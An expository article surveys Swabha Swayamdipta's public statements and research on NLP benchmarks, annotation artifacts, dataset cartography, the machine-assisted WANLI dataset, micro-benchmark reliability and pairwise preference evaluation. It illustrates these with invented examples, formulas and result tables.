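# Swabha Swayamdipta's views on benchmarks, evaluation and the reliability of language models

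## Who Swayamdipta is and what she has said in public

Swabha Swayamdipta is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC). She works on natural language processing and studies the data used to train language models and the tests used to compare them. She took her bachelor's degree at NIT Calicut in India, a master's at Columbia University and, in 2019, a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where Noah A. Smith and Chris Dyer supervised her. She then did postdoctoral work with Yejin Choi at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. According to USC Dornsife's profile *Swabha Swayamdipta, Ph.D*, she became a professor at USC in the autumn of 2022. She leads the university's Data, Interpretability, Language and Learning (DILL) Lab, and since November 2023 she has also been an associate director of its centre for AI and society.

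Much of what she has said in public concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score. Both can be misleading if the dataset contains a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer without being a reason for it.

In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benchmark has 900 sentence pairs, 300 for each answer, and that the people who wrote the contradictions often took a shortcut and used a negative word. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", they wrote "Nobody is playing a guitar". Say the second sentence has a negative word in 200 of the 300 contradictions, but in only 10 of the other 600 pairs, five of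 each kind. A program that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a negative word there and "follows" otherwise gets 495 pairs right, or 55%, compared with 33% for blind guessing. The program ignores the first sentence, so it can't be judging how the two relate, but it would rank above a model that did compare them and scored 50%.

The sources for her views on such problems do not deserve equal weight. The 2023 interview and the statement on her website give her opinions in her own words. Speakers normally write their own talk abstracts too, but they do so beforehand to attract an audience, so an abstract contains the claim and little of the evidence. Nearly all her papers have several authors, often with a student or postdoc first, and a sentence in one of them expresses the group's view rather than hers alone. A journalist's or podcast host's description of her views is evidence of what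 that person took from the conversation.

### Loopholes in the data, 2019 to 2022

Her invited talks in 2018 were about linguistic structure. By January 2019 she had added a warning about how models reach high benchmark scores. In *Learning Challenges in Natural Language Processing*, Swayamdipta (2019) described a talk in two halves. The first was on "scaffolded" learning, in which a model learns one kind of sentence structure to help it predict a related kind. The second was on patterns in data that give models "loopholes" to those scores. Models of the day had excellent reported results, some of them billed as better than human. On a closer look, she wrote, their predictions did not come from complex reasoning, and the success "can be largely attributed to exploitation of some artifacts of annotation". An annotation artifact is a spurious correlation left by the way people wrote or labelled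 the examples, like the negative words above. According to her own list, *talks*, she gave this talk at least four times between January and April 2019.

"Largely" is a strong word there, and the abstract gives no figures to support it. In the invented benchmark, a competent model would also get the 200 contradictions with a negative word right, and might do so by reading both sentences. The existence of a shortcut in the data does not prove that a given model used it. The claim needs experiments that distinguish using the shortcut from reading both sentences.

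Swayamdipta (2021), in *Addressing Biases for Robust, Generalizable AI*, kept the two halves and put both under the heading of bias. Undesirable biases in datasets hurt generalization, that is, a model's performance on data it has not seen, and she offered algorithms to reduce them. But she also described knowledge about the task, including the structures that underlie natural language, as a source of "useful biases" that modern architectures often ignore. So bias in her usage then was neither a moral term nor always a fault. It covered anything that inclines a model towards one answer before it has weighed the case at hand. (Her own list puts the first outings of this talk in February 2020. Georgia Tech announced it for February 2021, and the list, which otherwise runs backwards in time, has it above an entry for November 2020, so the earlier year looks like a slip.)

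A year later, Swayamdipta's abstract discussed scale and no longer mentioned linguistic structure. In *Mapping and Generating Datasets for Robust Generalization*, a talk at UC Irvine, Swayamdipta (2022) noted the rush to invest in scale and asked whether scale was the cure-all for datasets that people took it to be. She drew on data maps, which plot training examples by how confidently and how consistently a model learns each one. She and her colleagues had picked examples from certain regions of such a map, and people and a generative model built on them to create a new NLI dataset, WANLI. Swayamdipta wrote that she would argue for a "renewed emphasis on data quality over scale", which "could potentially" add to the field's successes.

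Her claim was about datasets and did not reject scale in general. The abstract contains no argument against larger models, and her evidence came from a single task. She remained interested in scale afterwards. Her list of talks includes one for Spotify in 2023 on controls and filters for generated datasets, and one for Intel in 2024 on using language models for "Scaling Data Creation". Going by those titles, she wanted more data, but filtered.

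In July 2022 she sat on a panel about the future of data collection at the *First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (DADC). Adversarial collection means having people write examples that a current model gets wrong. One invited speaker argued that this method can't produce a usable fixed benchmark because it can change the ranking of models arbitrarily. The objection is closely related to her own work on hard examples, but the programme doesn't include the panel's remarks, so it doesn't show whether she replied. She was also on a panel about the limitations of large language models in July 2023, but her list gives only its title and date.

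### The interview of October 2023

Swayamdipta gives the fullest account of her views in her own words in an interview that USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, published on 16 October 2023, after she had won two awards for early-career researchers. The school edited the interview "for style and clarity", so individual words are weak evidence of her views. It was also interviewing its own prize-winner and did not press her. But she had more room to explain herself than an abstract allows.

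The line in the piece that quantity does not always equal quality is the writer's paraphrase. Swayamdipta's own answers were more careful. She credited much of the field's recent progress to the ability to scale neural networks on very large datasets, then said that her own research "leans more toward analyzing the quality of data sets". That describes where she puts her effort, and it fits the view that scale has worked but its success has led the field to neglect something.

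Her more distinctive point was that data and models form a continuum. Much of the field's innovation had gone into better model designs, she said, but neither data nor models exist "in a vacuum", and she wanted to understand why certain datasets work better for certain models. If she is right, a dataset has no fixed quality, because an example that teaches a small model something may be trivial for a larger one. Data maps already reflect this idea, since an example's position on the map comes from training one particular model, and training a different model would produce a different map. The same reasoning applies to test questions, although she did not make that argument in the interview. A question that separated good models from bad ones in 2019 may no longer do so a few years later.

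Swayamdipta mentioned synthetic data, meaning examples written wholly or partly by a model, in half a sentence. She said that understanding the fit between data and models could be a starting point for designing better datasets or for generating data to train better models. She did not mention the obvious worry that a model's mistakes and tendencies pass into the data it generates to train the next model.

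In October 2023, Swayamdipta said researchers knew about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently, and about copyright infringement, and had "no concrete solutions" for either. But she welcomed the upheaval caused by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a challenge, because the models could do things people had thought impossible for machines.

She worried about social biases in generated text for a different reason: they can be subtle and hard to detect. Her lab's approach was to automatically find the subsets of data "that require careful human inspection". As another invented example, suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, 1,000 of them harmful, and the staff can read 2,000. If they read at random, they will find about 20 of the harmful ones. If a filter picks the 2,000 and catches 600, they will find thirty times as many. But nobody reads the other 400, which are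 likely to be the subtle cases. People therefore also need to read some of the outputs the filter passed over, to learn how much it misses.

Swayamdipta said that current models detect slurs easily but struggle with microaggressions, small slights that a reader can recognise only with context. She proposed teaching a model explicitly that people differ over what counts as hate speech, instead of leaving it to learn a definition from its training data. Such disagreement is difficult to benchmark because scoring usually allows only one right answer per question.

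### Models that write, 2024

In her 2024 talks, which were about text generation, she sounded more impressed. She began *Understanding LLMs via their Generative Successes and Shortcomings* (Swayamdipta, 2024), an online seminar for Cambridge in February, by observing that the abilities of large language models (LLMs) had outgrown what AI researchers had imagined. People were asking whether the training data or the model deserved the credit. She presented her group's findings on tasks that need knowledge, have human and social uses, or test more than a surface grasp of language. In May she gave a version of the talk at USC's Information Sciences Institute, titled *Understanding LLMs through their Generative Behavior, Successes and Shortcomings* (Swayamdipta, 2024), and called the resulting picture "partial yet complex".

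In both talks she also discussed how a language model picks its words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Truncation sampling discards the unlikely words and draws at random from the rest. It works well in practice, and in the May abstract she attributed the success of such standard methods to "the particular design behind LLMs". In 2019, by contrast, she had traced a model's behaviour to its dataset. She does not settle the question of credit that opens both abstracts.

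In November, Swayamdipta (2024) discussed pre-training, evaluation after training, and deployment in *Ensuring Safety and Accountability in LLMs, Pre- and Post Training*, a talk at New York University (NYU). She was to present a signature that identifies which model produced an output, so that someone can be held accountable for it. She was also to present "generation separability", a measure of how easily a judge can tell two models' outputs apart on a given test item, as a way to make evaluation more reliable. The last part of the talk concerned a finding that LLMs can understand unsafe or untrustworthy content but do not generate it. She described this work as ongoing, so the finding was not yet settled.

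### The statements of early 2026

On her website in early 2026, Swayamdipta introduced her work on safe and reliable language models with the maxim "What cannot be measured, cannot be improved." This quotation comes from a copy of the site on another host rather than from swabhs.com, and one sentence in the copy is garbled, so the exact wording calls for some caution. The maxim itself is safe to attribute to her group, because it was already on the DILL Lab's site in 2025, next to a news list that ended in November 2024. There the researchers went on to ask what makes one model better than another, "or are our test sets somewhat misleading us?"

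Taken literally, the maxim is too strong, since people improve many things they never measure. It also leaves out a danger she had been describing since 2019, that scores on a bad measure can improve without the ability it is meant to measure. She addressed this in the questions that followed, asking how to compare models' generative abilities reliably, how to make sure the assessment itself is robust, and whether equal performance carries over to safety in an application. Two models with the same score may fail on different items. If one fails on trivia and the other on advice to a person in danger, their equal scores don't show which one to deploy.

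Then she asked how to evaluate new capabilities "when we do not necessarily know the correct answer". This question goes deeper than the others because a benchmark usually needs an answer key, and nobody has one for some of the work people now want from models, such as a forecast or a plan for a client whose case has no precedent. An evaluator can instead rely on expert judgement, test whether the model's answers are consistent, or check parts of an answer, but each method can fail in its own way. She gave no solution. Her statement is a research agenda in the form of questions, so it is weak evidence of what she thinks is true, though good evidence of which problems she considers open.

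Swayamdipta also wrote that even the most reliable test may reveal little about the mechanisms that drive a model, and she made those mechanisms a second line of research. A third covers people working with AI in high-stakes settings and the question of when a general-purpose model will meet an individual user's particular needs.

Swayamdipta (2026) made firmer claims in *Small Samples, Big Reveal*, the abstract for a Stanford seminar on 22 January 2026. She wrote that an observer can recover a model's hidden prompt with high accuracy from the probabilities the model assigns to next words. She also wrote that researchers can evaluate models reliably with micro-benchmarks, small subsets used in place of a full benchmark, if the subsets are "of a certain size", even when they are chosen at random.

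The day before, Women in AI Research, a podcast that Jekaterina Novikova hosts, had released an hour-long conversation with her under the title "AI Safety Beyond Benchmarks". The published description is the most quotable text on her outlook, but it is risky to quote as hers because the hosts wrote it. According to the description, the conversation went beyond accuracy and benchmarks to the kinds of evidence people need to trust these systems in practice. The hosts used nearly the same wording three weeks later for a different guest, Letitia Parcalabescu, which suggests a theme of the show more than a phrase of Swayamdipta's. The description does establish the topics, which were inferring hidden inputs from outputs, the loss of privacy and user control that comes with personalization, and assumptions about model behaviour that lead to harm later. The hosts also named four papers she had written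 with others. Two are about homelessness and suicide prevention, one is about hidden prompts and one is about model personas, so none is about how to build a benchmark.

### From the quality of data to the reliability of tests

The short biographies that accompany her talks, which speakers usually supply themselves, show when her interests shifted. The University of Illinois' *Swabha Swayamdipta*, from 2019, lists representation learning and linguistic structure. USC's *Swabha Swayamdipta*, from her first years there, lists estimating dataset quality first, then data collection and human bias in datasets. In May 2024 dataset quality still came first, but was now followed by the evaluation of generative models. By November of that year, in NYU's *NLP and Text-as-Data Speaker Series*, evaluation came first and dataset quality was gone. Evaluation also comes first in the January 2026 biography.

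She has not explained the change in these statements, but a likely reason appears in the Stanford abstract, where she wrote that most popular language models are large and closed-source, which makes their behaviour hard to study. In 2019 a researcher could download the whole training set of an NLI model and count the negative words in it. An outsider studying a closed commercial model has only its outputs, but can still work on the quality of the test.

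She remained suspicious of high scores after her subject changed. In 2019 she objected to loopholes in the data a model learned from, and the lab's later site makes the same complaint about misleading test sets used to compare models. The claim about micro-benchmarks is harder to reconcile with this suspicion. In that work, a small sample counts as reliable if it ranks models as the full benchmark would, so if the full benchmark rewards a shortcut, a reliable sample will too.

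## Experiments on datasets: shortcuts, hard examples and generated data

Swayamdipta's 2019 warning about loopholes drew on an experiment that she and her colleagues had published in 2018. That experiment and the dataset studies that followed it, up to 2022, are now dated. They used classifiers that were trained on one labelled dataset at a time and were tiny by 2026 standards. But these studies contain most of the evidence for her claims about data quality.

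Many of these experiments used two NLI datasets, SNLI (about 550,000 training pairs) and MultiNLI (about 393,000, from a wider range of texts). For both, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three new ones: one that follows from it, one that may or may not be true, and one that contradicts it. One worker was given "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and wrote, in that order, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

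### What the second sentence gives away

The "not" in the sentence about taking money is a clue like the negative words in the invented benchmark. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured how much such clues reveal about the right answers in real datasets. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only which words and pairs of adjacent words occur, on the second sentences alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common answer scores about 35%.

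The workers had left several kinds of clues. Contradictions tended to contain "nobody", "sleeping" (which rules out almost any activity) and "cat" (many of the photographs behind SNLI showed dogs). Sentences that followed from the first used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, because their example answer for a picture of two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors." Neutral sentences added details such as "tall" or "sad". But none of the five words most typical of SNLI contradictions occurs in more than about 3% of them, so banning a short list of words would not have repaired the dataset. Other datasets had the same problem. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and others found that models given only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most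 common answer in six of ten NLI datasets.

To find out how much NLI models that read both sentences relied on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's first test set, it scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on the hard items. Since fastText got two thirds of SNLI right without seeing the first sentence, a score of 86.5% does not by itself show that a model can do natural language inference.

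The split supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the models relied heavily on artifacts. By construction, fastText scores zero on the hard items, so a model that used only fastText's clues would have failed nearly all of them, but this one got 72.7% right. Items may also be hard for other reasons, such as a doubtful label. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) offers some evidence against heavy reliance in the next generation of models. In that experiment, researchers trained models on both sentences, then tested them without the first. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that had replaced the systems of 2018, fell to about 35% on MultiNLI, no better than always giving the most common answer, while one older network still scored 45%. This result is also inconclusive, because a model that was never trained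 with the first sentence missing may default to one answer when it is, and still use the clues when it has both sentences.

### Deleting the predictable examples

Gururangan and colleagues already had doubts about repairing a dataset by removing its easy examples. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue to those. Models also learn real facts about language from easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal.

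In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) nevertheless tested an automatic version, AFLite, which needs no list of suspicious words. A RoBERTa model trained on a tenth of the data first converts each remaining example into a row of numbers. AFLite then repeatedly splits these examples at random, training a simple linear classifier on one part and testing it on the other. An example's predictability score is the share of its tests in which the classifier labels it correctly. AFLite deletes the highest-scoring examples and repeats this on the rest until too few predictable examples remain or the dataset reaches a set size.

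Filtering with AFLite reduced SNLI's training set to 92,000 pairs, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. With a random 92,000 pairs, RoBERTa still reached 88.3%, so the loss of data explains little of the fall. When RoBERTa was trained on second sentences alone, its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the newer model could find the clues and AFLite removed many of them. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and the researchers acknowledged that the filter may also delete examples that are easy for good reasons.

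They also supported filtering with out-of-distribution tests, which use examples from a different source than the training data. For these tests, they filtered less aggressively, leaving 182,000 pairs. The clearest gains were on HANS, a test set designed to expose models that judge by overlapping words. Accuracy on its three types of example rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Accuracy on most other tests changed by a point or two in either direction.

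In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) filtered SNLI down to a tenth of its size. Adversarial robustness, measured as accuracy on test items after small edits such as swapped characters or synonyms, fell from 79.65% to 64.25%. Much of this drop may reflect lower accuracy overall rather than greater fragility, since their table also shows a large fall on unedited items, and an automated attacker needed only slightly fewer attempts to fool the filtered model (51 against 54). Their results outside NLI are stronger evidence against filtering. It lowered average out-of-distribution accuracy from 32.9% to 21.4% in question answering and from 46.0% to 33.7% on images of digits, where even training on a random sample of the same size worked better. They report a gain on NLI, from 61.74% to 65.75%, but nearly every figure behind those averages is identical to one that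 Le Bras and colleagues had already published, so the gain should not count as a second confirmation.

Using a filtered dataset as a benchmark raises a separate problem. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that if the test contains only items that one model gets wrong, a rival can top the leaderboard by being "different without being better". The rival's own mistakes may fall on items that the filter has already removed. The test can also lose whole skills that the filter model has mastered. (Samuel Bowman was a co-author of the 2018 study, so this was partly an argument among colleagues.)

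Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this worry by running AFLite on four test sets with each of 18 models as the filter. Most of the models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI test. None exceeded 45% with the strongest filter, and the order of the models changed with the choice of filter. A model did especially badly when the filter came from the same pre-trained model. The filtered sets also contained too many items on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of the changes in rank are probably noise, since a few items can swap models that all score between 35% and 45%, but a noisy ranking is no more useful than a biased one. These results count against using AFLite to make a leaderboard, but are much less informative about filtered training data.

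Roy Schwartz, who had also worked on the 2018 study, and Stanovsky doubted in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that anyone could clean a dataset completely. In their toy training set, the reviews "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so no single word predicts the answer. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, but a dataset balanced for every combination of words contains nothing to learn. They left open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove the shortcuts and keep enough signal.

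Schwartz and Stanovsky also questioned whether a perfectly balanced dataset is desirable. People are usually happy to get a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a scene should assume the recipient is happy, even though this is sometimes wrong. A model trained on a perfectly balanced dataset would not learn that assumption. Schwartz and Stanovsky granted that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can help models generalize. They argued only against trying to remove every correlation, and that argument seems right.

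### Mapping a dataset

Later in 2020 Swayamdipta tried a different approach, the data map. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa on a dataset for several epochs (an epoch is one full pass through the training data). After each epoch they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct answer for every example. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ over n epochs, then

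confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

variability = √( [ (p₁ − confidence)² + … + (pₙ − confidence)² ] / n )

Confidence is thus the mean of the probabilities and variability is their standard deviation, and these are the map's two axes. Here are three training items with invented probabilities over four epochs:

| Item | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
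| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.04 | easy to learn |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 | ambiguous |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | hard to learn |

For item B, the distances from the mean are −0.35, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.35. Their squares add up to 0.37, a quarter of that is 0.0925, and the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.30. The order of the epochs doesn't affect the mean or the standard deviation, so an item that climbs steadily from 0.20 to 0.90 and stays there can have the same values as one that keeps flipping between high and low. "Ambiguous" therefore includes examples that the model learned late as well as ones it never settled on, and a person may find such an example clear.

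Most examples in the datasets were easy to learn. The researchers trained new models on only the most ambiguous third of each dataset. They compared these with models trained on all the data or on a random third, both on the dataset's own test and on an out-of-distribution test. In WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a model picks which noun fits a gap, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence answers a question. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

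| Dataset | Own test: all data | Own test: random third | Own test: ambiguous third | Outside test: all data | Outside test: random third | Outside test: ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 79.7 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| SNLI | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 63.5 |
| MultiNLI | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.1 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 66.9 |
| QNLI | 93.7 | 92.7 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

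On all four outside tests, training on the ambiguous third beat training on the full dataset, by 1.6 to 2.2 points. The gains are small, and the SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs instead of averages, but the gains were consistent even with two thirds of the data removed. On WinoGrande, the ambiguous third also did slightly better than a third chosen by AFLite. The method doesn't save computing the first time, because drawing the map requires training on the whole dataset.

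Training on ambiguous examples alone failed when the researchers cut WinoGrande to its most ambiguous 17% or less. The model answered at chance, although random subsets of similar size mostly worked. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples made training work. This usefully corrects the idea behind AFLite, because a model seems to need some easy examples to start learning, even though they add little beyond a certain number.

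The hard region was useful instead for finding wrong labels. The researchers trained a small classifier to spot mislabelled examples by their low confidence, then rechecked 50 examples it had flagged and 50 it hadn't in each of two datasets. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 4% of the others. In WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%. An algorithm that selected examples only for difficulty would treat many of these errors as valuable training data.

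Positions on the data maps of different datasets are hard to compare. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) proposed a measure in bits that allows the comparison. V stands for a family of models, such as BERT. The method trains one BERT model on the examples and another on the same answers with the text left blank. The usable information in an example is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the first model gives the correct answer divided by the probability the second gives it. With three equally common answers, the blank model gives 1/3. If the other model gives 0.9, the text supplied 1.43 usable bits. If it gives 0.1, the figure is −1.74, so the text misled the model or the label is wrong. A higher average over a dataset means that the dataset is easier for that family of models. Encrypting the text would preserve its information,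 but BERT could use almost none of it. In SNLI, the second sentence alone held roughly half the usable information of the full pair, which expresses the 2018 finding in a unit that can be compared across datasets. In a hate-speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words, including common slurs, held 0.49 of the 0.72 usable bits, which fits her later remark that models detect slurs but miss subtler slights.

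### Generated examples: WANLI

Data maps can also help decide what new data to make. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used one to build an NLI dataset written mostly by a machine, which was the main example in Swayamdipta's 2022 talk on quality over scale. They started with the most ambiguous quarter of MultiNLI. For each of these seed examples, they found four similar ones with the same answer and gave all five to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to continue the pattern. One seed paired a "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" with a 95 percent chance of a defect. GPT-3 produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

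To filter the new examples, which had no training history, the researchers ran each one through copies of RoBERTa saved after every epoch and kept the half on which the model's predictions changed most. Two crowd workers then labelled each example and could revise or reject it. Of 118,724 examples, 107,885 remained, and workers had revised only 3.54% of those. The low revision rate was partly deliberate, because in trial runs workers who rewrote freely had brought back the familiar artifacts. The workers' judgement was still essential, because GPT-3 often failed to copy the pattern of contradictions. The seeds were balanced between the three answers, but only 15% of the finished examples were contradictions.

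A RoBERTa model trained on WANLI's 103,000 examples beat one trained on MultiNLI's 393,000 on all eight out-of-distribution tests. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to defeat models. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI made the results worse on seven of the eight tests. For this task, a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset worked better than a large one, as she had argued.

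It is less certain why WANLI was better. The researchers could not afford to rebuild the dataset leaving out one step at a time, so the improvement might have come from the seeds, the generator, the filter or the workers. The mix of answers may also have contributed. MultiNLI, unlike WANLI, has equal numbers of all three answers, and WANLI's four largest gains came on tests that merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one answer. On the three tests that keep all three answers, the gains were between 1.8 and 8.8 points.

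WANLI also has artifacts. A classifier shown only the second sentence of each pair scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size and 33% for chance, so this problem was smaller than in MultiNLI. But a classifier shown only the first sentence scored 42.9%. MultiNLI's design prevents this by pairing every first sentence with all three answers. Words such as "second" and "was" had also become weak clues to the answer, for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues thought data partly written by a model would probably have its own artifacts, including social biases that an accuracy test would miss, and they warned against full automation. Swayamdipta didn't mention this concern about generated data in her 2023 interview, but the group had already published it.

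Researchers have since applied data maps to text generated by newer models. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) have six open language models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, write training examples for sentiment, emotion, parts of speech and sentence structure. They extend the formulas to tasks in which one example has many answers by averaging the model's probabilities over the labels, and compare the resulting maps with those of human-written data. In one of their four prompts, they give the generator easy, hard and ambiguous human-written examples and ask for more of the ambiguous kind. WANLI didn't test asking for ambiguous examples directly, since its generator was given only the seed's pattern and the filter selected the examples.

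The model trained in this work is still mostly RoBERTa, as in 2020, although Lago and colleagues repeat the maps with three others, one of them built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Mapping a large model's pre-training data would be a different task, because most of that text has no correct answer attached and the model typically trains on it only once or a few times, so there is no series of epochs to average over. Using a small model to select data for a large one may take less computation. Lago and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Mekala and others successfully cut the training data of larger models based on how quickly a small model learned each example. That result fits poorly with Swayamdipta's view that the value of an example depends on the model, unless mostly the same examples are hard for small and large models.

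## Tests of the tests: small benchmarks, preference ratings and hallucination metrics

By 2024 Swayamdipta and her co-authors had moved on to meta-evaluation, which tests evaluation methods instead of models. Four of their studies cover very small benchmarks, people's preferences between two outputs, automatic measures of hallucination, and how well a benchmark's questions match its user's purpose. Most of the models in these studies were small and open, and all are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are out of date. The findings about the tests depend much less on the models. For example, a sample of ten questions is noisy whichever models answer them, and a benchmark with no questions about the programming language Go can't be used to find out which model writes Go well.

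### How small a benchmark can be

Developers often need to compare many versions of a model, and running each one on 10,000 questions is slow and expensive. Earlier work had suggested that as few as ten well-chosen questions might do. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested this by asking how often a micro-benchmark puts two models in the same order as the full benchmark. The answer depends on how far apart the models are, so they calculated it separately for each size of gap:

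agreement(d) = share of model pairs about d points apart on the full benchmark that the micro-benchmark ranks correctly

MDAD = the smallest d at which agreement(d) is at least 80%

MDAD stands for Minimum Detectable Ability Difference. If a micro-benchmark has an MDAD of 5, it can't reliably rank two models that are 3 points apart. The 80% threshold is a convention from statistics, and a stricter threshold gives higher MDADs for every method.

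The researchers used stored answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers open models. They had answers from 366 models for MMLU (10,631 questions on academic and professional subjects) and 409 to 447 models for each of the other three benchmarks: the harder MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions), BIG-bench Hard (5,761) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). In each of 50 trials, they typically used 300 models to select the questions and 50 others to test the selection. They compared random sampling with four selection methods, including Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points groups questions on which the selection models' confidence rises and falls together, then takes the central question from each group. The tinyBenchmarks method uses those models' answers to estimate each question's characteristics before grouping the questions.

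With ten questions, even the best method, usually Anchor Points, could not reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20.

For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing ten questions ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With 500 questions, many methods, including random sampling, were right more than 90% of the time. An invented example shows why the number of questions matters so much. Suppose model A alone gets 6% of the questions right, model B alone gets another 4% right, and they do equally well on the remaining 90%. Ten random questions will contain, on average, one that separates the models. A leads in about 35% of such samples, B leads in about 20%, and they tie in about 45%. A random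 sample of 500 questions will contain about 50 that separate them, and A leads in about 91% of such samples.

Developers often compare models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were at most 5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had an MDAD of 5 or more, so more than half of the comparisons were unreliable. At about 250 questions (200 for GPQA), random sampling became competitive with the selection methods, and all MDADs across the full range of models were 2 or less. These results are the evidence for the phrase "of a certain size" in Swayamdipta's Stanford abstract.

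Very small selected sets can still be useful. Ten questions chosen by Anchor Points are enough to distinguish models more than about 4 points apart on MMLU-Pro, which may be all a developer needs for a first look. Small sets also identify the best model fairly well, because it is usually far ahead of most others. In the 8-billion-parameter group, the top model was more than 5 points away from two thirds of its rivals, compared with one third for a mid-ranked model. But the advantage of Anchor Points disappears as the set grows. When it selected 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 47% of its groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth of groups contained half the benchmark, so a few questions had to represent very many others.

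Later work on more benchmarks mostly supports random sampling, although it measures the error in models' estimated scores, which is a different test. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, estimated models' full scores on 44 text benchmarks from a tenth of the questions. The average error was 3.2 points for random sampling, 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.8 for Anchor Points. Occasionally a random sample was much worse, partly because similar models fail on the same questions, so an easy sample raises all their scores together. The team reduced the average error to 2.7 points by drawing several samples and keeping the one on which a few cheap models scored closest to their average on a larger pool. An equal rise for every model doesn't change their order, so it matters mainly when someone compares a new model's score on a sample with an old model's score on the full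 benchmark.

MDAD uses the full benchmark's ranking as the correct one, which is doubtful for models with close scores. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on questions that showed little sign of favouring one family of models over another. The overall rankings changed little. But among pairs of models from different families that had been within a point of each other, between 31% and 47% swapped places in four of five benchmarks, far more than under comparable random changes. The order of such a pair depends partly on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include, so there is little value in a micro-benchmark reproducing it.

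The problem persists with newer models. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that on its 899-question benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in 94% of random half-samples, but the benchmark could not distinguish models less than about 2 points apart. Some tests save effort by stopping as soon as a comparison is settled. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers by Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), even these tests may need almost the full benchmark when two models are close.

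### Preferences between similar outputs

Writing a summary or an essay has no single right answer, so evaluators often show people one output from each of two models and ask which they prefer. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, found that the result can depend on which outputs people see. For each of 100 news articles, raters compared five pairs of summaries from the same two models. They picked the same model all five times for only 46% of the articles. That is well above the roughly 6% expected from random choices, but an evaluator who collects one comparison per article can't tell which preferences are stable.

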